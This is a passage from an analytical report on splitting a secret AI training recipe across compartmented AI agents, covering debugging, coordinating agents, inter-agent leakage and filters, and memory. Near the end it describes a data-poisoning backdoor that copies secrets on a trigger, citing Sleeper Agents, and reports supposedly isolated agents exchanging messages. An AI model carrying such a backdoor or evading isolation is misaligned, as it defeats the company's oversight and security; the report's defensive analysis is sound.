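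| Sequential reasoning | Planning in Minecraft | Scores 39% to 70% lower | The current state of the task |
| Open-ended discovery | Relay programming | 4 of 40 problems solved | All the notes and code, for ten minutes |

AI research contains all four kinds of work. Running an agreed training job is a fixed procedure, and testing 50 filters for web text is mostly a parallel search. Inventing an optimizer is open-ended, and there is by far the least evidence on that kind of work. Project Euler problems are much tidier than research because they have known answers. Some of the command-line tasks involved training models, but these had set goals too. Nobody seems to have published a test in 2026 that divides a real AI research problem among agents that cannot read one another's parts.

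### Why dividing the work is not the same as hiding it

The workers in these experiments could usually get more context. Relay players could read all the notes, and Ought's judges could question experts who had read the whole text. Kim and colleagues' isolated agents could not talk to each other, but they had the same tools as a single agent. A secrecy scheme would block many of these sources of information. The results therefore probably overstate how well agents would work in strict compartments, except on fixed procedures, where the instructions already contain everything the worker needs.

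More context can sometimes hurt performance. Goldhaber and Evans mention a study in which people passed on what they had learned about using a tool. Receiving a theory of why the tool worked could make the next person do worse, perhaps because it discouraged experimenting. A company may therefore lose little by withholding wrong or premature explanations, if it can identify them.

Someone also had to decide how to divide the work. Meyerson and colleagues defined MAKER's steps in advance, and Ought's staff read each film review before breaking an argument about it into parts. Dividing work well requires knowing what the workers can do. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) tested language models that split small programming problems into subgoals and then tried to solve each one. Splitting let the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 solve 15 of 200 problems instead of 5, which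 is still useless in practice. Whoever divides a training recipe would therefore need to understand the agents as well as the recipe.

A direct test of the proposal would give three groups of agents the same research problem and amount of computation. The first group could read everything, the second would start in compartments but could ask for more context, and the third would have to stay inside its compartments. Comparing the first two groups would show how much dividing the work hurts performance, and comparing the second and third would show how much refusing requests for context hurts it. Researchers could then give one agent's files to an attacker and see how much of the group's improvement the attacker could reproduce. Ought (2018) planned a small version of the first part, with about five people, to find out how much harder it is to break down a problem when people are truly isolated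 from each other than when one person does the whole breakdown. Ought's 2019 and 2020 reports do not include a result.

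## Assembling the parts and diagnosing failures

The model can be disappointing even if all six compartments do good work. Once the parts exist, the company has to choose which changes to combine, test them together, scale them up, decide whether to stop a run that is going badly, and find the cause when a run fails. Nobody seems to have tried these jobs in a company divided this strictly, so the last column is a judgement based on how training teams describe their work.

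| Task | What the decision depends on | What probably suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which changes to combine | Each change's gain, its cost and what it might interact with | A sanitized summary, unless the changes are very unusual |
| Testing combinations | Identifiers and scores | A program |
| Scaling up | Results of small runs and rules for converting settings | A program while the rules hold, and a full view of the affected parts when they fail |
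| Stopping or rolling back a run | Loss, test scores and the cost of restarting | A program for sudden faults, a summary for slow ones |
| Finding the cause of a failure | What changed, what the team has tested, and the code of the suspected part | A summary to find the right compartment, then a full view of it, or of several if the cause lies between them |

### Testing the combinations

Suppose each of the six compartments proposes one optional change. The changes form $\binom{6}{2} = 15$ pairs and $2^6 = 64$ combinations, including the one with no changes. The assembly program can test all 64 combinations on proxy runs (a full factorial test) using only the changes' identifiers.

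Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which describes how the company trained an open model called SmolLM3, gives an idea of how much compute such tests need. The company's standard test trained a model with 1 billion weights for a day and a half on eight chips, or 288 chip-hours. At that rate, 64 runs would take 18,432 chip-hours, about 7% of the 276,480 that the final run took. Some questions needed tests that trained the full 3-billion-weight model on 100 billion tokens each. If those took as many chip-hours per token as the final run, 64 of them would take about 161,000 chip-hours, more than half the final run's total.

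The company could limit the test to 22 runs, covering the unchanged recipe, the six single changes and the 15 pairs. It would then miss any effect that needs three changes at once, and random error would mislead it more often. The program calculates an interaction from four runs, so the random error is twice that of a single run. The full factorial test contains 16 separate sets of four for each pair, and averaging them cuts the error to a quarter. With only one set per pair and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the program would have roughly an even chance of reporting at least one interaction that doesn't exist.

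Hugging Face instead recommends testing one change at a time, adding it to the recipe if it helps, and testing the next change against the new recipe. This takes fewer runs than testing every combination but can miss two changes that help only together. It also relies on people to pick promising changes and put them in a sensible order.

Teams sometimes run out of time to find out which fix solved a problem. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes early runs of a mixture-of-experts model in which the work became so unevenly spread that some experts collapsed. The team tried a lower learning rate and two other targeted changes. Each helped for a while, but the problem came back. The team then made six changes at once. This tested only one of the 64 possible combinations of those changes, so it could not show which ones mattered. One of the six had no effect because a bug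 had set its strength to zero.

A factorial test also doesn't show whether a result will hold at full size. In Hugging Face's experience, a change that does harm in a small run is safe to reject, but one that helps needs a longer test. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training an open model called 801, argues that once a question involves architecture, data and infrastructure together, the proxy study needed to answer it costs as much as the real run. That claim is too strong for a single well-understood setting, such as the learning rate that Kakao found cheaply with proxy runs, but it is more plausible for six changes that nobody has combined before.

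All 64 runs would also share the same training software. A fault in it could lower every score without changing the ranking, and the program would still pick a winner.

### A run that fell behind a smaller model

Something like this happened when Hugging Face trained SmolLM3. It started the final run on 384 chips, planning to train on 11 trillion tokens, and within hours the training speed collapsed. The dataset had overfilled the shared storage, so the team moved it to local disks, but the speed kept dropping. The team saw the same drops on each machine it tested alone, which ruled out faulty hardware. The drops shrank when the team shortened the planned run from 3.2 million steps to 32,000. The data loader, the software that feeds text to the chips, was building an index that grew with the length of the run.

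The team switched to an older loader, and the loss became noisier. This loader read long files straight through, so one bad code file could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the text solved the problem. A systems agent alone could have diagnosed the slow index, but explaining the noisy loss required knowing both the order in which the loader read the text and that the data contained long, poor-quality files, and these two facts were in different compartments.

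The relaunched run went smoothly for two days. At about 1 trillion tokens, the team compared the new model's test scores with those of SmolLM2, an earlier model with 1.7 billion weights, at the same point in training. The new model was doing worse, despite having nearly twice as many weights and better data. Its loss was falling and its scores were rising, so nobody looking at this run alone would have seen anything wrong.

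In terms of the six compartments, the suspects were as follows. The last column is an inference.

| Compartment | What the team knew | What its agent could have found alone |
|---|---|---|
| Data filter | It had tested the new mixture | No fault, though the agent might have wrongly blamed the mixture |
| Architecture | It had tested each change since SmolLM2 | No fault, though the agent might have wrongly blamed a change |
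| Optimizer and schedule | It had tuned the settings before launch | A normal, falling loss |
| Systems | It had never tested the splitting of layers between chips separately | The fault, given a reason to look for it |
| Post-training | It had not begun | Nothing |

SmolLM2 fit on one chip, but SmolLM3 needed tensor parallelism, which splits each layer between two chips. The team had not suspected tensor parallelism because its earlier tests of the 3-billion-parameter model had used it and given sensible results. But those tests compared one split model with another, so the fault would have affected both.

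To isolate the cause, the team trained a model of SmolLM2's size with SmolLM3's architecture, data and settings, once with the layers split between two chips and once without splitting them. The split version had a higher loss and lower scores. The team then compared the weights of the two versions and found that both chips were using the same random seed, the number that determines which random starting weights a chip generates for its part of a layer. If a layer should have started with 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, it might instead have started with 0.3, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.1. This repetition made the model learn less efficiently.

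A few lines of code fixed the bug by giving each chip a different seed, and split and unsplit runs then matched. To check the fix further, the team trained 3-billion-weight models with the old and new recipes. Both now beat the old 1.7-billion-weight model, and the new recipe did better than the old one. Hugging Face found and fixed the bug within a day of noticing the gap. It restarted the run from the beginning because the faulty model was heading for about the same performance as SmolLM2 with almost twice the compute. Restarting and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth as much as the final run.

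A systems agent could have run the decisive test alone, using identifiers for the architecture, data and settings, but it would have had no reason to because the speed and loss both looked normal. The team had a reason because it had seen SmolLM2's scores and knew what had changed and what it had already tested. A sanitized summary could have given the agent this information without revealing any technique: "data changed, tested; architecture changed, tested; layer splitting new, untested."

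So a summary would probably have led to the bug about as quickly as a full view did. This was an easy case, though, with one cause in one compartment and careful tests of nearly everything else. It is also much easier to write the right summary after someone has found the bug.

### Causes that lie between compartments

The 801 team had a harder problem. Its model was a mixture of experts with 30 billion weights, and training included a penalty for sending too much text to the same experts. In one pilot run, the penalty seemed too strong and spread the text too evenly. In the next, two of the 48 layers became badly unbalanced, although the average across all layers looked normal.

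Agents compared these measurements with more than 130 versions of the infrastructure code and 106 kinds of setting. According to *No Second Run*, they traced the problem to a change in how the code applied the penalty, which interacted with how the optimizer updated certain weights. The diagnosis drew on training measurements, systems code and optimizer settings, and the report concludes that "no single team could have closed that loop alone."

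The evidence for this diagnosis is weaker than for the seed bug. The team weakened the penalty a hundredfold, lowered the learning rate and gave the part that assigns text to experts a different optimizer. It later changed how it calculated the penalty and which weights it shrank during training. At 3 trillion tokens, the imbalance in the worst-affected layer was about 5 in the main run and over 14 in the second pilot, but it later rose sharply in the main run too. The team never tested the changes separately, so the explanation may be incomplete.

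The report also says its agents resolved five such problems in about a month, and estimates that this kind of work can otherwise take months. The developers had no comparison team and are promoting their own system. Still, they expected causes to cross team boundaries, so they gave the agents records from every team, which is the opposite of dividing the recipe.

An agent that stays in one compartment may also keep trying the wrong kind of repair. Marin, an open project, had unstable loss while training a model with 32 billion weights. According to its published training log, the team tried limiting large gradients, capping the size of updates and skipping outliers, none of which made much difference. They eventually solved the problem by switching to an architecture with QK-Norm. An agent confined to the optimizer could have tried all the earlier repairs, but it couldn't have changed the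 architecture.

A program can sometimes send evidence of a failure to the right compartment. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated through the model's whole context. If the assembly program records which text went into each batch, it can send the data agent the passages that preceded a spike without telling it anything about the optimizer. This works because someone can guess which compartment needs the evidence, but the 801 team's imbalance could have come from the architecture, the optimizer, the systems code or the data.

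### Deciding whether to stop

Stopping a run requires less detail than explaining why it went wrong. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes a severe loss spike after about 464,000 steps. Software detected it immediately, restarted the job and notified the team. On another occasion, the team let a narrow spike pass, but it returned to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones. A program could apply a rule like that without access to the recipe.

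But it might not be able to act before the damage. *K2-Horizon* (2026) found that gradient size gave a useful warning only in the last ten steps before a spike. In the first phase of its largest model's training, 69% of the spikes happened on branches the team later discarded when it resumed from an earlier checkpoint.

A training run that disappoints gradually is harder to judge. The 801 model's average test score stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, which might have persuaded someone to stop training. The team also gave checkpoints of the model a small amount of post-training and scored them on different tests. On those tests, the average rose from 65.34 to 66.83. The checkpoint that scored best before post-training came third afterwards, and the one that had been sixth came first.

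The team ran the extra training only once per checkpoint, so some of these differences may be noise, but the overall rise makes it less likely that the model had stopped improving. A program could produce both sets of scores, but whoever decides whether to continue would also need to know how much continuing would cost and whether the company can repair a suspected fault partway through. A summary could cover this once someone has found the fault. For example, the seed bug affected the model from its first step, which made a restart more attractive.

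### How far automated tests can narrow the view

RAND's level 5 allows staff in the most sensitive compartments to work in only one, although Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recognise that AI researchers often need to combine insights across domains. They advise companies to structure the work so that few people need more than one compartment, but don't explain how. The experts they consulted disagreed sharply about measures that slow research down. Those who favoured strict security mostly accepted that it would slow research a great deal, and argued about whether the secrets were valuable enough to justify that.

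The argument for a narrower view is that good tests of each part leave fewer failures to investigate across compartments. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before a long run. The system compares each part with a trusted reference that does not come from the code under test. For example, it trains a few layers for one step and compares the resulting gradients with those from an independent implementation.

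Plumbline found 61 problems across three training frameworks and five models. Of these, 32 were silent: training continued with no error message and a falling loss. Checks on individual parts were the first to find 29 of the silent problems, while checks on whole runs were the first to find only one. In one case, the software had loaded some of a model's weights the wrong way round. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48 but still fell, and the run passed the whole-run checks.

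Like SmolLM3's bug, another fault came from splitting layers between chips. When the software split each layer eight ways, some weights received eight times the correct gradient. A systems agent could find such a bug by testing only its own part. Plumbline might have missed SmolLM3's bug, because its checks start from the weights of released models, and the seeds affect only a model that starts from random weights. But it would be easy to add a check that compares the starting weights with and without splitting.

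Plumbline's agents usually still had to read code to find the cause. They traced 50 of the 61 problems to the code itself, although tests had often narrowed the search first. When a job on eight machines ran out of memory, for instance, a small test reproduced the error on one machine in about three minutes and showed that the length of the text mattered. The agent then read the attention code and found an operation that needed far too much memory. In a divided company, the test could run anywhere, and only an agent in the architecture compartment would have to read the code.

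These results are encouraging for division, but Amazon's agents had access to the whole software stack, and a human reviewer approved their plans and confirmed each problem. The frameworks and models were also public. Plumbline could not check the layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash because no independent implementation existed yet, and a company's unpublished technique would lack one too. A second agent in the same compartment could write a reference implementation from the design notes, but if it were a copy of the first agent, it might misread the notes in the same way.

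Even with a perfect reference, the checks show only that the software carries out the recipe correctly. Correct software can still apply a balancing penalty that is far too strong, or pair an optimizer with an unsuitable architecture. To find such a mistake, someone has to suspect that two parts are a bad match, which is hard when a part is known only as "optimizer K7".

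## What the coordinating agent sees

Most systems that use several AI agents for research put a coordinating agent, or orchestrator, in charge. It is the most likely to notice that two parts of a recipe don't match well, because it is told about both. The same knowledge makes it a thief's best target, even if it has never opened a file in any of the six compartments.

### One round of coordinated research

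Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes how this works in a product that answers questions by searching the web:

1. The lead agent analyses the question, makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the software cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It creates subagents, often three to five, and gives each an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and limits on the task.
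3. The subagents search in parallel and return condensed findings.
4. The lead agent combines the findings. If they leave gaps, it revises the plan and creates more subagents.
5. Once it has enough material, another agent adds the citations.

The lead agent has to describe tasks in detail. In early versions, it gave short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage, and one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A coordinating agent that assigns AI research would have the same problem, and it cannot explain what a specialist should work around unless it knows something about the other parts of the research.

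On Anthropic's internal test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about four times as many. Much of the gain may come from the extra tokens, since token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a separate browsing test. Anthropic also warns that such teams are a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and improving a tightly coupled training recipe is probably such a task.

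Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes scientific hypotheses, has a similar structure. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes a Supervisor agent that turns a scientist's goal into a queue of tasks. Other agents generate hypotheses, review them, rank them through debates and refine the best. The Supervisor regularly records statistics, such as how many hypotheses still need review and how far the ranking has progressed. An agent could manage such a queue using little more than counts and scores, but it would need more information to judge whether the hypotheses were good.

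*RSI-Master* (2026) applies the idea to improving AI models. Worker agents run the experiments and return short summaries with references to the records, and Reviewer agents compare the work of one or more Workers. The Main Agent runs no experiments itself. It reads these reports, can request further records that its role allows, and revises its hypotheses. The system removes restricted test questions and reference answers from a Reviewer's report before the Main Agent receives it. A company could remove secret techniques at the same point if it could recognise them.

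Newer software may also have made coordination cheaper. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares a conventional agent with coordinating software built by the company Writer, which can delegate to subagents. Over 22 business tasks, Writer's software used 38% fewer tokens on average (8,800 instead of 14,200) and cost 41% less. Its results were worse in 7 of the 48 combinations of model and capability, all with smaller models and mostly in work that needed a lot of coordination. The tasks typically took under a minute, so they are weak evidence about the cost of research that lasts for weeks.

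### How the recipe reaches its context

Suppose the company asks a coordinating agent to make its next model better at programming without using more computation. The last column is an inference about what the agent would learn.

| Step | What the agent reads or writes | What it could learn about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The goal, past results and possible changes | Which parts produced gains and which ideas failed |
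| Describing tasks | "Find more code for the last tenth of the run" | The secret schedule, which the data agent has to work around |
| Receiving results | Scores, summaries and error reports | The technique behind an improvement, if the specialist explains it |
| Revising the plan | Results from several compartments together | How the parts interact, which no specialist knows |
| Choosing the final combination | The changes to include | The full list of techniques, and possibly their settings |

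How much the coordinating agent sees depends on the system. In *AgentJet* (2026), the leader writes a blueprint for every experiment and regularly checks the result folders, so it sees the full design of each experiment. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), the coordinating agent works from summaries, and the details stay in files. To keep those details from the agent, a company would also have to block it from opening the files.

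*Build Your Personalized Research Group* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) gives a full example of an agent coordinating others through their reports. Only the manager agent keeps track of the whole project. In a project on detecting phases in a model's training, an agent preparing files for a paper forgot to include a link to the experimental data. The writing agent couldn't find the data and reported failure. The manager worked out the cause from the two reports, had the link restored and got a finished paper. A reviewing agent gave the paper 5 out of 10 because it covered only one model and one dataset. The manager then ordered more experiments, and the revised version got 7.

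The manager solved the first problem without knowing anything about the research, although the problem was easy because the preparation agent had mentioned the missing link in its report. To respond to the review, the manager had to know what the experiments had covered.

Li and colleagues also let agents pass each other file names instead of retyping the contents, because exact settings tend to get lost when agents restate them. A coordinating agent could forward a file name without being able to open the file.

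Even rare mistakes in the summaries add up. Suppose each specialist's report has a 2% chance of revealing its technique, and that these chances are independent. After 20 reports from every compartment, the coordinating agent would know each technique with probability $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$. On average, it would then hold about a third of the recipe's logarithmic gain, slightly more than the data agent holds in the invented six-part recipe. After 100 reports from each, it would hold about 87%.

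### Protecting the logs

The coordinating agent's logs contain its plans, the tasks it assigned and the reports it received. A thief who copied them would get most of what the agent had seen, including ideas that failed, without controlling the agent. The logs may be more useful than the code, because they record why the company chose each technique.

Shortening the agent's memory doesn't solve this. The leader in *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) loses its conversation history after each cycle, but it can write to a memory log and read files, so anything it saves can return in the next cycle. Deleting the logs would make failures hard to investigate. Anthropic learned why its agents were missing obvious information only after it added full tracing. It also monitors patterns in the agents' decisions without reading the conversations, and a company could give most of its engineers that kind of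 record. The full logs need the same protection as the most valuable combination of parts they describe.

### Leakage between agents

Information can also flow back out to agents that should not have it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured this in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, using 485 scenarios from business, finance, healthcare and law. Each scenario had protected information, such as an account number or a legal strategy, and rules about who could receive it. They ran each scenario with the original two agents and then with larger groups, whose extra agents had no right to the information. The figures below are for the model Qwen3-32B with no attacker present.

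| Communication structure | Agents | Scenarios in which an extra agent received the information |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 2 | 0%, by definition |
| One coordinator and six workers | 7 | 35.3% |
| Everyone connected | 4 | 45.6% |
| Everyone connected | 7 | 44.1% |
| Everyone connected | 10 | 44.7% |
| One head, two sub-coordinators and four workers | 7 | 49.9% |

The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The larger groups mainly spread the same leaks to more agents.

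The ranking of structures doesn't hold generally. In the larger groups, GPT-5-mini leaked to extra agents in 57–66% of scenarios and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9–12%. Leakage also depended on the coordinating software. The main experiment used LangGraph, which gives the agents a shared state. With AutoGen, whose agents pass messages, leakage in the hierarchy fell to 24.7%. When information had to go through at least one other agent to reach an extra one, it got there in 2.8% of AutoGen runs and 60.3% of LangGraph runs. Ogundoyin and Ikram think this is because AutoGen's agents had to repeat the information at every step, which would mean that retelling loses secrets as well as useful settings.

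In the hierarchy, Gemini passed on structured facts such as phone numbers at most 3.7% of the time, but it passed on confidential strategies 27.6% of the time and internal notes 36.4%. This is bad news for AI research, because a training technique is more like a strategy than a phone number. Agents also leaked in 25.9% of turns in which another agent asked them to confirm a specific guess, compared with at most 2.7% of turns of any other kind. A coordinating agent requests this kind of confirmation when it asks whether a gain came from the new learning rate.

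The study found no case among 172,949 pairs of agents in which combining two agents' views revealed a secret that neither already had. This is weak reassurance that a divided training recipe would stay secret. An agent can't infer a person's diagnosis from their account number, but the parts of a recipe are chosen to suit one another, so an agent that sees some of them may be able to infer others.

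### Filtering messages

Ogundoyin and Ikram then built a filter, RECONS, that looks for protected information in a message, checks whether the recipient may have it, and disguises or removes it if not. Without a filter, 96.7% of the items that should have been blocked got through, and RECONS reduced this to 29.25%. These figures count items, not scenarios, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Removing everything the detector found, regardless of the recipient, lowered the leak rate to 28.3%, but let through only 20.5% of the information that recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1% for RECONS. The evidence for that advantage comes from only 10 of the 405 test scenarios.

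Of the remaining leaks, 95.5% were items the detector missed. Information whose sensitivity depends on its meaning, such as a diagnosis or strategy, still got through 55.7% of the time. A filter for AI research would have to recognise a paraphrase of an unpublished optimizer, which would probably require a description of the optimizer. The filter would then hold the secrets of every compartment and process all the messages between them, so a thief might target it instead of the coordinating agent.

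Another approach is to decide in advance what the recipient needs. In *MNC*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) have the application's developer write several possible replies, from a full explanation to a bare receipt. Software then sends the least revealing reply that still lets the recipient do its job. In their example, an agent arranging a meeting learns which time suits a colleague but not why the other times don't.

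The team tested this with three small language models on MAGPIE, a benchmark in which agents have to coordinate while keeping some facts private, and ran each method 600 times. The last column shows how much more accurately an attacker could guess the private facts from the internal messages than from the public result alone.

| Method | Tasks completed | Attacker's extra accuracy |
|---|---|---|
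| No filtering | 37.3% | 32.6 points |
| Minimum-need messages | 56.7% | 3.5 points |
| Also limit total disclosure over time | 47.3% | 2.6 points |
| Also send difficult cases to a trusted broker | 37.8% | 1.7 points |

Limiting messages to what the recipient needed improved both privacy and performance, perhaps because small models handle short, fixed replies better. A frontier model might gain less. Adding further protections then erased the performance gain.

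A second test is closer to a coupled recipe, because some of its 400 tasks could not be completed without evidence derived from private information. Agents with no filter completed 86.5% of the tasks and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of them. Minimum-need messages cut exposure to 4.2%, but the agents completed only 68.4% of the tasks. With both the limit on disclosure and the trusted broker, they completed 80.4% and exposure was 1.6%. The broker, which works directly on the private information and returns only an answer, handled 41.6% of the cases. In AI research, a broker like this would combine the parts of the recipe.

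Each MNC message also carries rules about who may forward, log or store it, and when it expires. When Xu and colleagues sent the same text with and without these rules, 99.9% of attempts at forbidden reuse succeeded without them and 0.4% with them. A company could use such rules to let a coordinating agent read a summary without leaving a copy in its logs, but this would make later failures harder to trace.

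### The case for full shared context

Many engineers would say that withholding context from agents is a mistake. Yan (2025) argued this in *Don’t Build Multi-Agents*, written for Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, one agent builds the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another builds the bird. The first might produce scenery that looks like Super Mario, and the second a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both agents the original instructions helps, but their styles could still clash because each makes decisions the instructions don't cover. Yan concluded that agents should share their full record of actions, not just messages, and that a single agent working through the task in order is usually more reliable.

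The argument applies to a training recipe. An optimizer agent that tunes its method with a small batch has made a decision about the systems code, and it may not mention that decision in its report. A better task description or a careful summary will not help if nobody realises there was a decision to report.

Anthropic's account, published a day later, is a partial reply. Anthropic's subagents only read and report, so their choices rarely conflict, and the lead agent writes the answer. But the company agreed that tasks with many dependencies were a poor fit for this setup.

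Ten months later, Yan narrowed his position in *Multi-Agents* (2026). Cognition had found that several agents could work well together if only one of them made changes and the others advised it. Cognition's reviewing agent catches an average of two bugs in each set of changes proposed by its coding agent, Devin, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it starts without Devin's context, because it questions decisions that Devin took for granted and has less irrelevant text to process. These are Cognition's figures for its own product, and Yan doesn't say how many bugs a reviewer with shared context would catch.

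This supports giving a reviewer less to read at the start, but not denying it access to the files, since Cognition's reviewer can look up whatever it needs in the code. Yan reports that manager agents gave overly rigid instructions when they didn't know the code well, wrongly assumed that their subordinates knew what they knew, and did not pass one subordinate's discoveries on to the others without special work. A manager without access to the code would probably do worse.

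The two sides therefore disagree less than it seems, since both accept that an agent can start with little context if it can get more when a problem turns up. The agent can't get more when that context is kept secret, so the early argument for full context is a stronger objection to dividing a recipe than it was to ordinary teams of agents. RSI-Master's compromise lets the Main Agent request authorised records, which helps only if someone is willing to authorise the record it needs.

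### Four ways to limit what it sees

A company could limit what the coordinating agent sees, split its job, or give the job to software or people. Nobody seems to have compared these designs on a secret recipe, so the table is based on judgement.

| Design | What it sees | What it cannot decide | Remaining single point of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with only identifiers and scores | "K7 with D3 scored 61.2" | What new technique to try, or why a combination failed | The program that translates identifiers into parts |
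| Several agents, one for each stage | Its own stage and summaries of the others | How to divide computation between stages, or which stage caused a shared fault | Whoever settles disputes between the stages |
| Ordinary software | Every part, as files to combine | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | The server and the people who can change its code |
| Small group of cleared people | Whatever they ask for, up to the whole recipe | Thousands of small questions a day | The people, their notes and their devices |

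A coordinating agent that sees only identifiers and scores is well suited to searching for good combinations of existing parts. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes two agents that chose new experiments from a leaderboard of earlier ones. But the leaderboard showed the full configurations, so the agents could use what they knew about learning rates and architectures. If it had shown only identifiers such as "K7" and "D3", they would have had little besides the pattern of scores to guide them. The scores could also show someone trying to steal the recipe which compartment is worth targeting.

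**One agent for each stage.** How much of the recipe each agent holds depends heavily on where the stages are divided. In the invented recipe, an agent in charge of everything before post-training would hold 80% of the logarithmic gain. If four agents separately handled data, architecture and systems, optimizer and schedule, and post-training, none would hold more than about a third. The four would still have to negotiate over computation, and a head agent above them to settle this would recreate the original problem. The LangGraph results also suggest that an extra layer of management gives little protection if the agents share state.

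**Ordinary software.** In *AlphaLab* (2026), the dispatcher is a plain Python program that doesn't call a language model. It queues experiments, sends them to the chips and allows two attempts at repairing a failed one. By default, it ends a campaign after 20 experiments in a row bring no improvement. Such a program won't follow a malicious instruction hidden in a report, so it is a good choice for runtime assembly. But AlphaLab still needs an agent, the Strategist, to understand the results and propose experiments, and the workers' findings accumulate in a shared playbook.

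A company can vet people for access to the whole recipe and have them investigate mismatches between any two parts. However, vetting failed with Klaus Fuchs, the Manhattan Project physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, and people are slow. If 1,000 agents each sent one report a day and a person needed five minutes to read it, each day's reports would take 83 hours to read, which is full-time work for about ten people. They could save time by approving research directions instead of reading every result, as the Supervisor agent does in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026). Other agents submit a research proposal, commit to it for a fixed period and can change direction only in exceptional cases. This would suit independent projects better than a recipe whose parts depend on each other, because a discovery in one compartment may mean that another should change direction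 at once.

The most practical arrangement is probably for software to run the routine combinations, an agent to choose among identifiers, and people to look only at results that seem wrong. If one in 50 of 1,000 daily reports needed an hour of their attention, three people could handle the resulting 20 hours of work. The company would still need a rule for choosing which reports to send them, and one based on crashes and rising loss would have missed the SmolLM3 bug.

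## How shared memory and continual learning rejoin the parts

An agent instance that works on the optimizer one day and the data filter the next can know both parts of the recipe if it keeps notes. Confining instances to compartments therefore protects the recipe only as long as they forget what they learned in earlier ones, and AI companies are working hard to improve agents' memory.

The proposal requires that no instance's view contain the whole recipe $R$. After $m$ tasks, an instance that remembers everything has the view

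$$V(m) = V_1 \cup V_2 \cup \dots \cup V_m$$

where $V_j$ is what it could read during task $j$. Each $V_j$ can fall well short of $R$ while their union contains all of it. The same applies to a series of short-lived instances that pass on one set of notes, and any other instance that can open those notes gets their contents too.

### Five places where a discovery survives

Suppose an instance in the schedule compartment discovers the secret schedule from the earlier example, which holds most of the computer code back until the last tenth of the training run. The company shuts the instance down that evening, but by then the discovery may exist in several other places.

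The instance has probably written the secret in the project notes so that the next instance doesn't repeat the tests. This is harmless if only schedule instances can open the notes, but if the whole project shares one notes folder, instances in every compartment can now read the secret.

The note may also be in a retrieval database, which lets agents search documents by meaning. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When a data agent searches for how much code to collect, the closest match may well be the schedule agent's note, even though the data agent was never told about it. To keep the note from the data agent, the database has to check permissions for every passage it returns. It often keeps its own copy of the text, so deleting the original note may leave the passage searchable.

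The code repository holds the new schedule and usually a message explaining the change. It also keeps earlier versions, so anyone with access to the history can read lines that an agent has deleted. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list experimental branches, training checkpoints, chat logs and drafts of conference papers among the places where less secure copies may remain.

An agent can infer the discovery from experiment logs even if nobody wrote it down. If the logs record the share of code in each batch and the final score of each run, an agent that reads forty of them can work out which schedule did best.

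Finally, the company may train its next research model on transcripts of its agents' work so that the model knows the company's methods better. If thousands of transcripts mention the late code, even instances in the data compartment may know about it from the start, and nobody can find that knowledge in the weights and delete it. The surest remedy is to go back to a copy of the model from before that training. Anyone who stole the new model's weights might also get part of the recipe, though companies guard weights better than notes.

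Information may pass between agents by routes that the company doesn't know about. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages.

### Code assistants and training data

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that code assistants can pass one team's technique to another, and their warning also covers systems that automate research. The company can limit such a tool to the permissions of the person using it, but that doesn't help if the tool learned another team's code in training.

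RAND's rule that a model trained on secret techniques must stay inside the same security boundary as those techniques mainly addresses models whose outputs reach outsiders. A company could comply fully by drawing the boundary around all its employees, and its research model could still carry the schedule into the data compartment. Dividing the recipe therefore requires a separate boundary around each compartment.

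Training on transcripts also creates a risk of data poisoning. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe an attack in which poisoned training data makes a model behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a date, and then copy secrets to a less secure place. They cite Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research, in which models inserted security flaws into code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Anthropic's researchers planted that behaviour and controlled the training, so their result doesn't show that an outsider could do the same through a few transcripts. But research agents read web pages and outside code, and some of that text will end up in their transcripts.

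### How quickly the parts accumulate

Suppose an instance keeps its memory and the company assigns each of its tasks at random to one of the six compartments. A company has little reason to shuffle agents on purpose, but software that gives each new task to the next free agent would come close. The chance that a given compartment has not come up after $m$ tasks is $(5/6)^m$, so the average share of compartments the instance has seen is

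$$1 - \left(\frac{5}{6}\right)^m$$

This share is 67% after six tasks and 89% after twelve. If the parts' multipliers are independent, the instance has on average seen the same share of the recipe's logarithmic gain, because it is as likely to have seen a valuable part as a minor one.

Seeing all six takes longer, because later tasks often repeat old compartments. The first task always brings a new one. After that, five of the six are new, so the next new one takes $6/5$ tasks on average, the one after that $6/4$, and so on:

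$$\frac{6}{6} + \frac{6}{5} + \frac{6}{4} + \frac{6}{3} + \frac{6}{2} + \frac{6}{1} = 14.7$$

An instance that did three tasks a day would therefore see the whole recipe in about five days. After four days, or twelve tasks, 44% of instances would have seen all six compartments.

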